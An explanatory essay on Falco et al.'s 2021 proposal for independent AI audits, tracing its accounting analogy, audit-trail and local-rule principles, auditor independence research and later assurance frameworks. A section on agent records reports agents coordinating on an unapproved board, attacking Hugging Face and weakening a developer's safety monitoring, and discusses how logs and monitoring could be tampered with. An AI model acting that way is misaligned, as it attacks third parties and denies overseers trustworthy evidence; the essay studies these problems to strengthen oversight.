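# Falco et al.'s proposal for governing AI safety through independent audits

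## The 2021 paper and the financial audit it takes as a model

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues, proposes checking automated systems much as accountants check company accounts. Nature Machine Intelligence published it in July 2021 (volume 3, pages 566 to 571, according to the University of St. Gallen's record) as a Perspective, a format for argument rather than new experiments. The 20 authors came from government, industry and universities in seven countries. They included two NASA researchers, an employee of the insurer Swiss Re, a Singaporean official who led work on that country's AI governance framework, and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. They ran no trial of their audit and did not estimate its cost, although they criticize earlier proposals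 partly for costing too much.

The paper concerns highly automated systems, meaning systems that analyse data, decide by algorithm and then act on the decision automatically, with consequences for society. Falco and colleagues begin with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and of Tesla cars, and they concentrate on health care, transport and financial trading. Each industry would decide which of its systems need an audit. The paper's examples are broader than its definition, because they include medical diagnostics, where software often only advises a doctor, who then acts.

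Falco et al. define safety as physical, emotional and financial, a division they take from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Under a narrower definition, a trading program would hardly count as a safety risk. The broad definition also makes the auditor's job harder, and they do not explain how to measure emotional harm. They leave out effects on the environment and on social justice, but say the same principles might help there.

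By 2021 companies, governments and charities had written many statements of AI ethics. Falco and colleagues cite a survey of 84 of them, in which transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60. There was broad agreement on values, but a statement of values does not let anyone check whether a developer has followed it, and it sets no penalty if the developer has not. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) describes much the same gap between principles and practice three years later, with developers' self-audits still voluntary and often ignored.

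Falco et al. propose the Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS, pronounced "eyes"), built on three "AAA" principles. Under Assessments, developers identify a system's risks, and ways to reduce them, before anyone uses the system. Under Audit trail, the system records its operation so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Under Adherence, the system follows the rules of each place and industry in which it operates. Insurers, courts and government agencies would create pressure to take part.

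### How a financial audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which show what it owns and owes and what it has earned and spent. In the United States, the accounts must follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), a shared set of rules on matters such as when a sale counts as income. An independent accountant, the auditor, then examines them. According to *All About Auditors* (2002), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the auditor studies the company's internal controls, inspects its books, observes, asks questions and seeks confirmation of figures. With enough evidence, the auditor gives a written opinion on whether the accounts are fair and follow GAAP in all material respects. If the evidence does not support a favorable opinion, the company must change its accounts or go without a standard report.

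Auditors also classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or its agent examines the company, as when a carmaker inspects a supplier's factory. In a third-party audit, the company hires an outside party. The yearly audit of a listed company is a third-party audit, as IAAIS would be, though Falco and colleagues also want companies to build yearly first-party assessments into their internal controls.

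Some people thought first-party audits would be enough. *Outsider Oversight* quotes the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested that internal audits of algorithms may be "better than regulations" and cited the success of corporate reporting on environmental, social and governance matters. *Outsider Oversight* treats that reporting as a warning, because the category covers topics from global warming to executive pay. A company that audits itself in such a broad category has considerable freedom to choose what it measures. The main attraction of the accounting model is that shared rules and an outside examiner remove most of that freedom.

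### The analogy, step by step

IAAIS would start with a consensus process, open to all stakeholders, that turns existing laws, guidelines and good practice into shared audit rules. Accounting needs two sets of rules. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, explains that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the standards for company accounts and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors. Falco and colleagues describe a single set, so someone would still have to decide how many cases an AI auditor should test and how much evidence is enough.

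Each audit rule would then have one of two answers, compliant or non-compliant. This differs from financial auditing, the proposal's model. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the standard for the auditor's report, the auditor gives one opinion on the accounts "taken as a whole". The auditor examines evidence "on a test basis" and aims for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, roughly one big enough to matter to an investor. An auditor with reservations can give a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one. The profession acknowledges that all of this takes judgement.

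ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation directed by Ryan Carrier, one of the paper's 20 authors, argues for stricter rules. It runs an audit scheme that is also called IAAIS. According to its *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an auditor who faces an ambiguous criterion will presume non-compliance to be safe, so every criterion must be clear enough to answer yes or no, and no auditor may certify a company as partly compliant. Yet only the criteria worded with "shall" are strict requirements. Where the wording is "should", a company can comply either by taking the recommended step or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not taking it. An auditor could therefore correctly record "compliant" for a system that lacks the recommended safeguard. It is also much harder to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a car will recognise a pedestrian than about whether a document exists.

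An outside auditor makes these findings, and the public receives the conclusion without the trade secrets behind it. Carrier described this exchange in an article for Communications of the ACM, explaining that the auditor's contract gives full access to whatever the audit requires, while the company keeps its intellectual property from competitors. But a listed company publishes its accounts along with the auditor's opinion, so an investor can dispute either. The closest equivalents in IAAIS would be disclosure of known risks and a public store of anonymous accident data, both of which Falco and colleagues favour. They do not specify how much of the evidence behind a particular finding outsiders would see.

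Falco et al. write that the audit would guard company secrets "while protecting society with a liability shield from the independent auditor", but they do not explain the liability shield. The term usually means protection from lawsuits, so they may mean that a company that passed its audit would have some defence in court. That would help the company, but it would help society only if it drew more companies into the scheme. It would also fit poorly with Shneiderman's earlier views. The slides for Shneiderman (2017), *Algorithmic Accountability*, call for no "hold harmless" contracts, in which one party agrees not to hold the other responsible for damage.

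The phrase more probably means that the auditor is liable for a wrong finding, so injured people can also pursue the auditor. In an interview with Brunner for the Swiss foundation CognitiveValley, Carrier said that auditors "attach their liability" when they attest that a company has complied, and ForHumanity holds the auditor liable for the final report. But Falco and colleagues concede later in the paper that AI auditors are not currently legally liable for misreporting a system's safety. They mention damage to reputation and suggest that licensing bodies might one day fine or disbar offenders.

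Accountants have faced much stricter liability since the Securities Act of 1933, the US law on selling shares to the public. Gordon (1933), in *Accountants and the Securities Act*, explained the law to a meeting of accountants that October. Anyone who bought a security could sue the accountant who had certified a materially false statement about it, even if the buyer had never read the statement. The accountant then had to prove that they had investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Gordon advised accountants to work as though the money belonged to a widow or child in their care. Falco et al. may have this protection in mind, but it came from a statute, and they do not propose an equivalent one for AI auditors.

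### What happened in 1973

Falco and colleagues argue that the model can spread quickly, but the historical record does not support their example. They write that GAAP came into place in 1973 and that the SEC required listed companies to adopt it in less than 18 months.

Audits were common before any general law required them. Wiesen (1978), *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, cites 1933 testimony that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. The exchange had asked companies applying for a listing to promise audited accounts since April 1932. In the 1933 act, Congress required companies offering securities to the public to provide a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement certified by "an independent public or certified accountant", words that remain in the U.S. Code's *Schedule of information required in registration statement*.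 The bill had at first provided for government auditors. Colonel Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, testified on the bill, and when a senator asked him who audited the auditors, he answered, "Our conscience." After his testimony, senators changed the bill to require independent accountants instead.

The rules developed later and slowly. According to Wiesen, the term "accepted principles of accounting" entered use through a 1934 document that grew out of work between accountants and the exchange. In 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume accounts misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support". Auditing rules lagged behind accounting rules. By 1939, auditors had been certifying accounts under federal law for six years, but when the SEC examined the McKesson & Robbins case that year, it found that the profession recommended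 physical inspection of a company's inventory without requiring it.

In 1973, FASB replaced an earlier board as the body that wrote the accounting rules, in what an SEC commissioner called the third formal effort to develop accounting principles. That December, the SEC announced in its *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973) that it would treat FASB's standards as having the authoritative support it had demanded since 1938. It also left the older principles in force. The SEC's *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003) describes the decision the same way. The SEC therefore recognised the new board within months of its formation, and this may be the part of the 2021 paper's account that is true. But the SEC did not introduce GAAP at that point, and companies had been legally required to file audited accounts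 for forty years.

The story probably reached the paper through Carrier, who told Brunner a similar one in about 2020. In Carrier's version, the accounting industry agreed on its rules in 1973, and the SEC mandated annual audits for all publicly traded companies in 1975. ForHumanity's *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* states more cautiously that FASB created GAAP in 1973 and the SEC "eventually" required it, but this still puts the beginning four decades too late.

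Congress required companies to be audited and gave investors the right to sue after the stock market crash of 1929, and accountants worked out most of their rules under that pressure. The accounting firm PwC, in a comment that NTIA quotes, calls the system "a child of crisis". The dates matter because the mistaken version implies that once an industry agrees on good rules, the regulator will soon make them compulsory. The actual history suggests that even well-drafted AI audit rules might remain voluntary for a long time. The McKesson case also suggests that a mandate that arrives before the methods are ready can produce certificates based on superficial checks.

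The years before 1933 offer a better precedent for the proposal than the one Falco and colleagues chose. Wiesen credits the development of auditing in that period more to the stock exchange than to the new laws. The exchange was a private gatekeeper that could get companies to accept audits because it had something they wanted. Falco and colleagues hope insurers will play a similar role for AI.

### Where the proposal came from

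Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had called for independent oversight of algorithms in an opinion article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2016, through planning reviews in advance, continuous monitoring during use and retrospective analysis after a disaster. In *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, on the radio programme Science Friday, Shneiderman compared the retrospective analysis to the NTSB's work, with independent reports that everyone could read. The Assessments and Audit trail principles follow fairly directly from these ideas. But the models in 2016 were mostly public bodies, which are rather different from a private auditor working under contract to the company. In slides from the following year, Shneiderman paired continuous monitoring with the Federal Reserve and retrospective analysis with the NTSB,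 and raised the question of subpoena power, the legal power to compel evidence.

That figure came from ForHumanity. Carrier founded it after 25 years in finance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's profile *Ryan Carrier*, and ForHumanity dates its audit scheme to 2016. The 2021 paper shares with Carrier's interview the name IAAIS, the phrase "infrastructure of trust", and the requirement that audit rules be implementable, measurable and binary. In the main text, the authors present the scheme as their own proposal and do not name ForHumanity as its origin. They also thank the participants in a workshop on assured autonomy held by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that brings computing researchers together.

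The connection appears in the paper's declaration of interests. Carrier, the scheme's founder, is ForHumanity's executive director. Falco and Shneiderman, the paper's two lead authors, are ForHumanity fellows, a title the organisation gives to especially committed volunteers. ForHumanity is a charity, but it licenses its audit rules to auditors and consultants, so it would gain income as well as influence if governments or insurers required IAAIS. All three were therefore already committed to the model they recommended, and they did not test it against any alternative.

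## Carrying out the audit: risk assessment, operating records and local rules

Each AAA principle calls for something that the company produces and the auditor checks. Falco and colleagues describe the company's part in some detail but say little about the auditor's, so later manuals and standards are a better guide to what an auditor would do.

### Assessments before use

The developer lists the system's risks and ranks them by estimated likelihood and severity. The ranking is used to decide which risks to reduce first and how closely a human should supervise the system. The developer then reduces the risks and puts evidence that it has done so in the product's specification. Falco and colleagues want the list to cover risks to everyone the system might affect, because developers can miss some of the risks they create.

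Auditors can use existing standards to help them assess risk. IEC 31010 explains how to choose assessment techniques. BSI's standard BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), lists 20 ethical hazards of robots and advises how to reduce each one and check the result. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade-press summary, reproduces the entry on robots that wrongly trust a human. The risk is "malign or inadequate human control", and the suggested checks are software verification and expert guidance.

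An auditor would struggle to turn expert guidance into a yes-or-no answer. The foreword to BS 8611 also rules out any claim of compliance, because the standard offers recommendations, not requirements. An IAAIS auditor could therefore confirm that a company had considered the 20 hazards, but could not certify the company against the standard. BSI (2023) has since replaced that edition with one that updates the table of hazards, but the new edition is also guidance.

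The developer also has to show that its precautions work. For features that engineers understand well, Falco et al. (2021) recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design always has a certain property. An engineer might prove that a car's software never unlocks the doors above a certain speed. Engineers cannot prove in the same way that the car will recognise every pedestrian, because they have no mathematical definition of everything a pedestrian might look like to a camera. For features like this, Falco et al. recommend stress tests, which put the system through difficult conditions. A stress test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include, and Falco et al. do not specify how many are enough.

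Even a good assessment can go out of date, because a learning system or the world around it may change until the developer's assumptions no longer hold (model drift). Falco and colleagues want the yearly assessments to catch this, but they do not say how large a change should trigger a new audit. According to BS 8611, robots that start out identical may learn differently and come to pose different risks. An auditor who tests one such robot may learn little about the others.

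Falco et al. also call for feedback from people who deal with the system, which they acknowledge was not existing practice. They suggest a standard review of whether the system meets its users' expectations of safety. This would miss many of the people at risk who are not users, such as pedestrians who could be hit by an automated car.

The largest gap is the lack of what the paper calls a "building code", a set of minimum specifications that every system of a given kind must meet. Researchers had proposed such codes for general software and for medical devices, but Falco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet developed one for highly automated systems, and they leave this to future research. They welcome new documentation such as Google's Model Cards and IBM's FactSheets, but these describe a system without setting minimum requirements for it.

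AI has no equivalent of a building code, so auditors mostly check the company's process. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) lists six types of evidence: contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals, public disclosures and physical testing. Even physical testing can mean reading records of past events. A company can show that it made a decision properly by producing minutes of the debate, a written analysis of the trade-offs, and a statement of the remaining risk it accepted.

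Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish direct assessment, where the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, where the company runs the tests and the auditor examines the evidence. They base their procedures on indirect verification because it is more efficient and keeps auditors from judging their own tests, but they concede that direct assessment may better prevent rubber-stamping.

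With indirect verification, a company could pass the audit with excellent paperwork even if its hazard list omits the most important hazard. ForHumanity also lets the company define the boundaries of the audited system in its contract with the auditor, though the company has to justify what it leaves out.

### The audit trail

The company must record what the system senses, decides and does, and the auditor checks that an investigator could reconstruct a failure from the record. Falco and colleagues model this record on the aircraft flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues explain in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) that larger aircraft began to carry recorders in 1958. Early recorders stored navigation data and control movements, while modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters.

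The right data to record differ by industry, and the paper leaves the choice to the designers of each recorder. For cars, requirements were emerging from the NTSB's guidance on what its investigators need after a crash. A medical device would record the time of every keypress along with its sensor readings. Trading firms already record each trade, but they may also need to record how software contributed to the decision.

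Investigators combine a recorder's data with witness interviews and physical evidence to work out what happened in an accident, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In 2021 robotics had neither a standard recorder nor a standard investigation procedure, and the paper says that it needs both, along with investigation agencies that the public trusts. If an audit rule required only the recorder, a company could comply even if nobody was able to use the data.

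Falco and colleagues also want recorders to capture near-misses, citing good evidence that reporting and acting on them improves safety. They would require companies to add records of accidents and near-misses to the public store of anonymous data. This goes further than aviation, where airlines disclose individual incidents voluntarily. The non-profit MITRE Corporation compiles those reports, and the public sees only the parts of the combined analysis that an industry safety group approves.

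Mandatory disclosure conflicts with Falco et al.'s promise to protect trade secrets. Data detailed enough to explain why a car failed to detect a pedestrian may also show competitors how the car perceives the road, and lawyers may want to use it in court. Removing the company's name may not help much if only one company runs driverless cars in that city. The paper does not specify who would anonymise the data or which details to remove. Public databases of AI incidents still rely mainly on news and other public reports, according to a comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), so they contain outsiders' observations rather than recorder data.

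Work on the recorders has advanced slowly. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who helped write the 2021 paper, proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. In 2022 they and two colleagues published the first draft, version 0.1, of an open standard for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. But apart from a header, the draft requires each operating record to contain only the robot's clock time and a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum.

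Cars are further ahead, as the engineering body IEEE published a standard for vehicle recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021. But according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a car's recorder can hold as little as the last 30 seconds, while a flight recorder typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours.

### Records that an AI agent can alter

AI agents, which pursue a goal by using tools such as web browsers and code, fit the paper's definition of a highly automated system. Unlike an aircraft, which cannot edit its flight recorder, an agent may be able to change the files that document its work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes what an agent's log can contain: the instructions it received, its responses and written reasoning, its use of tools, the results, and details such as times and error codes.

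*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The paper concludes that evidence about agents should not rest only on records that the agents can influence. In October 2026 OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Investigators cannot make up for a bad record by running the agent again. The second run is a new experiment, as *NovaFabric* (2026) points out, and the provider may have changed the underlying model in the meantime.

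Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records by who could have altered them without detection.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with a digital fingerprint lodged with an outside witness | A provider that invents the record before signing it |
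| 3 | Records made inside protected hardware that proves which code ran | Someone who compromises the hardware itself |

The audit gets the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on. On this scale, the draft ethical black box would probably get a 1, because the operator can rewrite the records even though the robot cannot. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it does not require tampering to be detectable.

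A genuine record can also mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a company that keeps digital fingerprints of public web pages. It had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. Each fingerprint could be correct and properly signed yet cover only the beginning of the page. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, the auditor may use it only as evidence about the part observed.

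They also calculate how many faults different audits would find, but the figures come from a model whose parameters they chose, not from measurements. In one case, an internal team checks an agent with a second agent from the same model family, reads the provider's logs, and finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that such logs can reveal. This figure assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, so that the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first missed, and that the team reports 60% of those catches. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model's more useful result, which does not depend on these numbers, is that if the operator can rewrite the log, even an excellent auditor who relies on it will not detect the rewriting.

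*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that investigators from outside the company often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation to get lasting evidence at all. An audit contract could solve this problem for the auditor, but not for a researcher or an injured person without a contract.

### Adherence to local rules

Under the third principle, the company may have to show that it complies with several sets of rules at once. Falco and colleagues give the example of a robot in an assisted-living home, which may have to follow one city's privacy rules as well as health care regulations. When an audit raises doubts about whether a system has followed the rules, an independent oversight board would decide.

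Falco et al. propose a national board for each industry, with local chapters where needed. Nevada or New England, for instance, could add its own requirements to those of a national vehicle board. They concede that this would mean more regulators and higher costs, but expect small boards to be more agile than a single regulator like the SEC. They do not say who would appoint the members, or which board would take precedence when a system belongs to two industries.

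ForHumanity words its criteria to refer to whatever laws apply, so that the same criterion works in many countries. Scotland, for example, protects people from discrimination by socioeconomic status, while US law does not. ForHumanity supports gender equality but will leave it out of its criteria for a country that does not accept it. "Compliant" can therefore mean different things in different places, and this part of the audit offers little to people whom local law does not protect.

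Falco et al. (2021) also suggest a more aggressive option, having the local network that a system runs on enforce the rules. The idea comes from *Death by AI* (Falco, 2020), which proposed a separate network for a city's autonomous systems. Suppose a car allows two seconds to receive a warning from the collar of a dog in the road, but the network is so busy that warnings take three. The network would alert the car to the delay, and the car would slow down. The network could also detect conflicting commands and help systems to fail safely. Falco acknowledged that it was unclear whether these were the right functions and that nobody knew their costs or benefits. A network that can control every car in a city would also be an obvious target for attackers, and Falco et al. accept that it would have to withstand them.

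California has since found a simpler way to give local officials some of this control. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) announced rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message. The manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The message goes to the company, so the city does not need a separate network. An existing state agency issued the rules, not a new industry board.

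### Three audit rules for an invented fleet

These tasks are hard to reduce to yes-or-no rules, as an invented example shows. A company runs 1,000 self-driving cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 50 million miles in total. The cars fail to recognise one pedestrian per 10 million miles, so the company should expect 5 failures a year. Its engineers then find a fix that removes 80% of these failures, leaving 1 a year.

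An audit rule under Assessments might require the developer to "reduce the rate of missed pedestrians to an acceptable level." The repaired fleet misses one pedestrian per 50 million miles, so it would comply if the limit were one per 20 million miles but fail if it were one per 100 million. The paper gives no limit. One could be based on the general principle in BS 8611 that a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a human doing the same thing. Someone would then have to measure how often human drivers miss pedestrians.

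Even with a limit, the auditor would need a lot of evidence. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, together with a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Over 50,000 miles, the unrepaired cars would have a 99.5% chance of not missing anyone and the repaired cars a 99.9% chance, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about this hazard from the test mileage.

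A full year of driving by the whole fleet is more informative, but chance still affects the result. If failures are independent of each other, an auditor who allowed at most one failure a year would have a 26% chance of rejecting the repaired fleet and a 4% chance of accepting the unrepaired one.

A rule for the audit trail might read, "Each car shall keep its sensor, decision and control data from before every missed pedestrian." This does not specify how many seconds of data to keep, so a recorder that holds 30 seconds complies if the auditor requires 20 and fails if the auditor requires 60. The rule also needs to define what triggers the car to save the data. Many near-misses involve hard braking, but a car that never detected the pedestrian has no reason to brake. If hard braking is the trigger, the recorder will overwrite the data from the cases that investigators most need.

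An Adherence rule might read, "The cars shall give way to pedestrians wherever local law requires it." If the auditor applied this literally, a single failure could make the whole fleet non-compliant, and even the repaired fleet is expected to have one a year. The auditor could pass the fleet only by tolerating some violations. California's two-minute rule is easier to audit because the state set the limit, but an auditor would still have to decide whether one late car in 1,000 matters.

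Later audit schemes have not removed this difficulty. Lam and colleagues want criteria that allow an "unambiguous opinion", but still rely on the auditor to judge whether the evidence is good enough. They wrote criteria for New York City's law on hiring software, under which a company must disclose how often the software selects people from each group compared with the most favoured group. The criterion sets no limit on the gap, so a company can meet it even if the gap it discloses is very large.

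ForHumanity puts thresholds in guidance for auditors rather than in the binding criteria, and treats the choice of some thresholds as an ethical decision for the company's experts. An auditor could therefore find the invented company compliant whether it tolerated one missed pedestrian a year or five, as long as the auditor accepted its documented reasons for that number.

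## The auditor's independence, and how later research revised the proposal

AI auditors are not legally liable for false reports, so Falco et al. rely on reputation to keep them honest, and perhaps later on licensing, fines and disbarment. Ideally, these penalties would outweigh anything an auditor could gain by falsifying a report, as Falco et al. believe they largely do for financial auditors already.

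Falco et al. mention that misconduct could result from the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone hired to act for others has interests of their own. An AI auditor is supposed to act for the public, but Falco et al. do not say who would choose or pay the auditor. If the audited company does both, reputation may work against safety, because a company that needs a certificate may prefer a lenient auditor, while the public wants a strict one. Companies can also learn which auditors are lenient long before the public, which may find out only when a system fails.

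### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, is the best-known example. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Carrier's article in Communications of the ACM. Andersen was therefore often checking arrangements it had helped design. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed.

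A trial in India gives much stronger evidence than a single scandal. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) spent two years studying 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied these auditors' pay to their accuracy.

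Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Their more honest audits also led plants to reduce their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how well central payment would work without repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring a robot's safety, and the company may have updated the robot's software since the first visit.

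In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the factory before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Better-trained teams reported more violations. The study was not an experiment, and a factory might have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the first ones. But the result on payment agrees with the Indian trial and with research on car inspections, which found that owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars.

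Financial auditing has improved less than Falco et al. suggest. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted consulting for audit clients and created the PCAOB to inspect auditors. Its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 40% of the audits reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The accounts may still have been correct. The inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, the threat of penalties has not been enough to make auditors thorough, even if it deters most of them from lying.

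### ForHumanity's reply

Carrier calls Enron "an outlier of the most extreme kind" and contrasts it with "the 99.99% of regular audits", but gives no source for that figure. An audit can also be poor without causing a scandal.

Carrier's other answer is to separate roles. A firm that audits a company may not also advise it or help it prepare for the audit, and someone other than the auditor must write the audit rules. ForHumanity includes these conditions in its licences for auditors. The conditions would have stopped Andersen from earning the $27 million, but it could still have lost $25 million a year by upsetting Enron. The results from India suggest that this remaining conflict is serious.

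Carrier also concedes that fraud and malfeasance "will ALWAYS defeat a transparent system". Any rules clear enough for honest companies to follow will also show dishonest ones how to get around them. Carrier would therefore design the audit for companies that want to comply, and expects the law and the markets to catch the others eventually.

This is a bigger problem for safety than for accounting. A court may be able to recover some of the money after a company lies in its accounts, but if a carmaker hides a fault from its auditor, people may discover it only through fatal crashes. An IAAIS certificate would be reasonable evidence that an honest company had been careful, but poor evidence that a company was honest, and the public has most to fear from dishonest companies.

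The concession may also be too pessimistic. The auditors in Gujarat knew the pollution limits and that someone might repeat some of their measurements, but they didn't know which ones, and false reports fell sharply. An AI auditor could likewise publish the rules while keeping the particular tests secret.

### Who should choose and supervise auditors

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew lessons from other fields, including finance, food and nursing homes. They concluded that a third-party audit may be no better than a self-audit if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and faces few consequences afterwards. They recommended that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that auditors be paid from a central fund, as in Gujarat.

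Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit in which the auditor reviewed documents about only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Raji and colleagues reject trade secrecy as an excuse for withholding access, because every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information. The US standards agency NIST, for example, tests companies' face recognition models through a special interface that protects the models.

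They propose a register of all audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply for it. A company could then no longer commission an audit and hide a bad result. Falco et al. do not explain what would happen to the report of a failed audit.

The evidence on licensing, which Falco et al. hope will eventually discipline auditors, is mixed. Several studies found that the strictness of licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to accountants' quality. Inspections seem to work better, with one study finding that PCAOB inspections raised audit quality by driving weaker firms out of the market. Training helps too. In one study, food safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code to the same conditions, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. AI auditors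 would probably disagree at least as often at first, even if every audit rule had only two possible answers.

This makes it important that someone checks the auditors. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to write standards for AI audits and revise them as the technology changes. They argue that publishing more standards without such a board could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and many companies would ignore them. ForHumanity already writes and revises audit rules, but it would be a poor choice for the board because it earns licence fees from the auditors it would have to discipline.

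Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, question whether private auditors should do all of the work. They studied nine audit regimes in other industries and recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to an advanced AI model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit a company's management and security, and test its models without that access. Government would need far more expertise than under the 2021 proposal. Stein et al. estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

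### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed later plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like Falco et al. (2021), some of the 2026 team have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain work if audits became common.

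Brundage and colleagues supplement a verdict like the one in IAAIS with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rates how much confidence the verdict deserves.

| Level | What the auditor has to work with | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, outside access to one system, and limited internal documents | Standard tests of this system found no glaring problems | Dangerous abilities that are hard to bring out, and anything the company hides |
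| AAL-2 | Several months, partial access to the models' internals, internal records and staff interviews | The company followed its stated procedures in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, full access to all models, and continuous monitoring | The company has probably not hidden any major training run or serious safety gap | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
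| AAL-4 | Permanent monitoring, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it wants to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a developer offers the public a well-protected chatbot but secretly runs a copy without safeguards for its own staff. An AAL-1 auditor would test the chatbot and might correctly find no problem with it. An AAL-2 auditor would look at more of the company but still assume it was not actively hiding anything. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment, but the unprotected copy needs no new training run and could be easy to hide, and only AAL-4 is designed to find it reliably.

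Carrier's concession about fraud therefore applies fully to AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two lower levels, which Brundage et al. recommend for now. They want AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would also need records like those in the top grades of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, and few companies keep such records.

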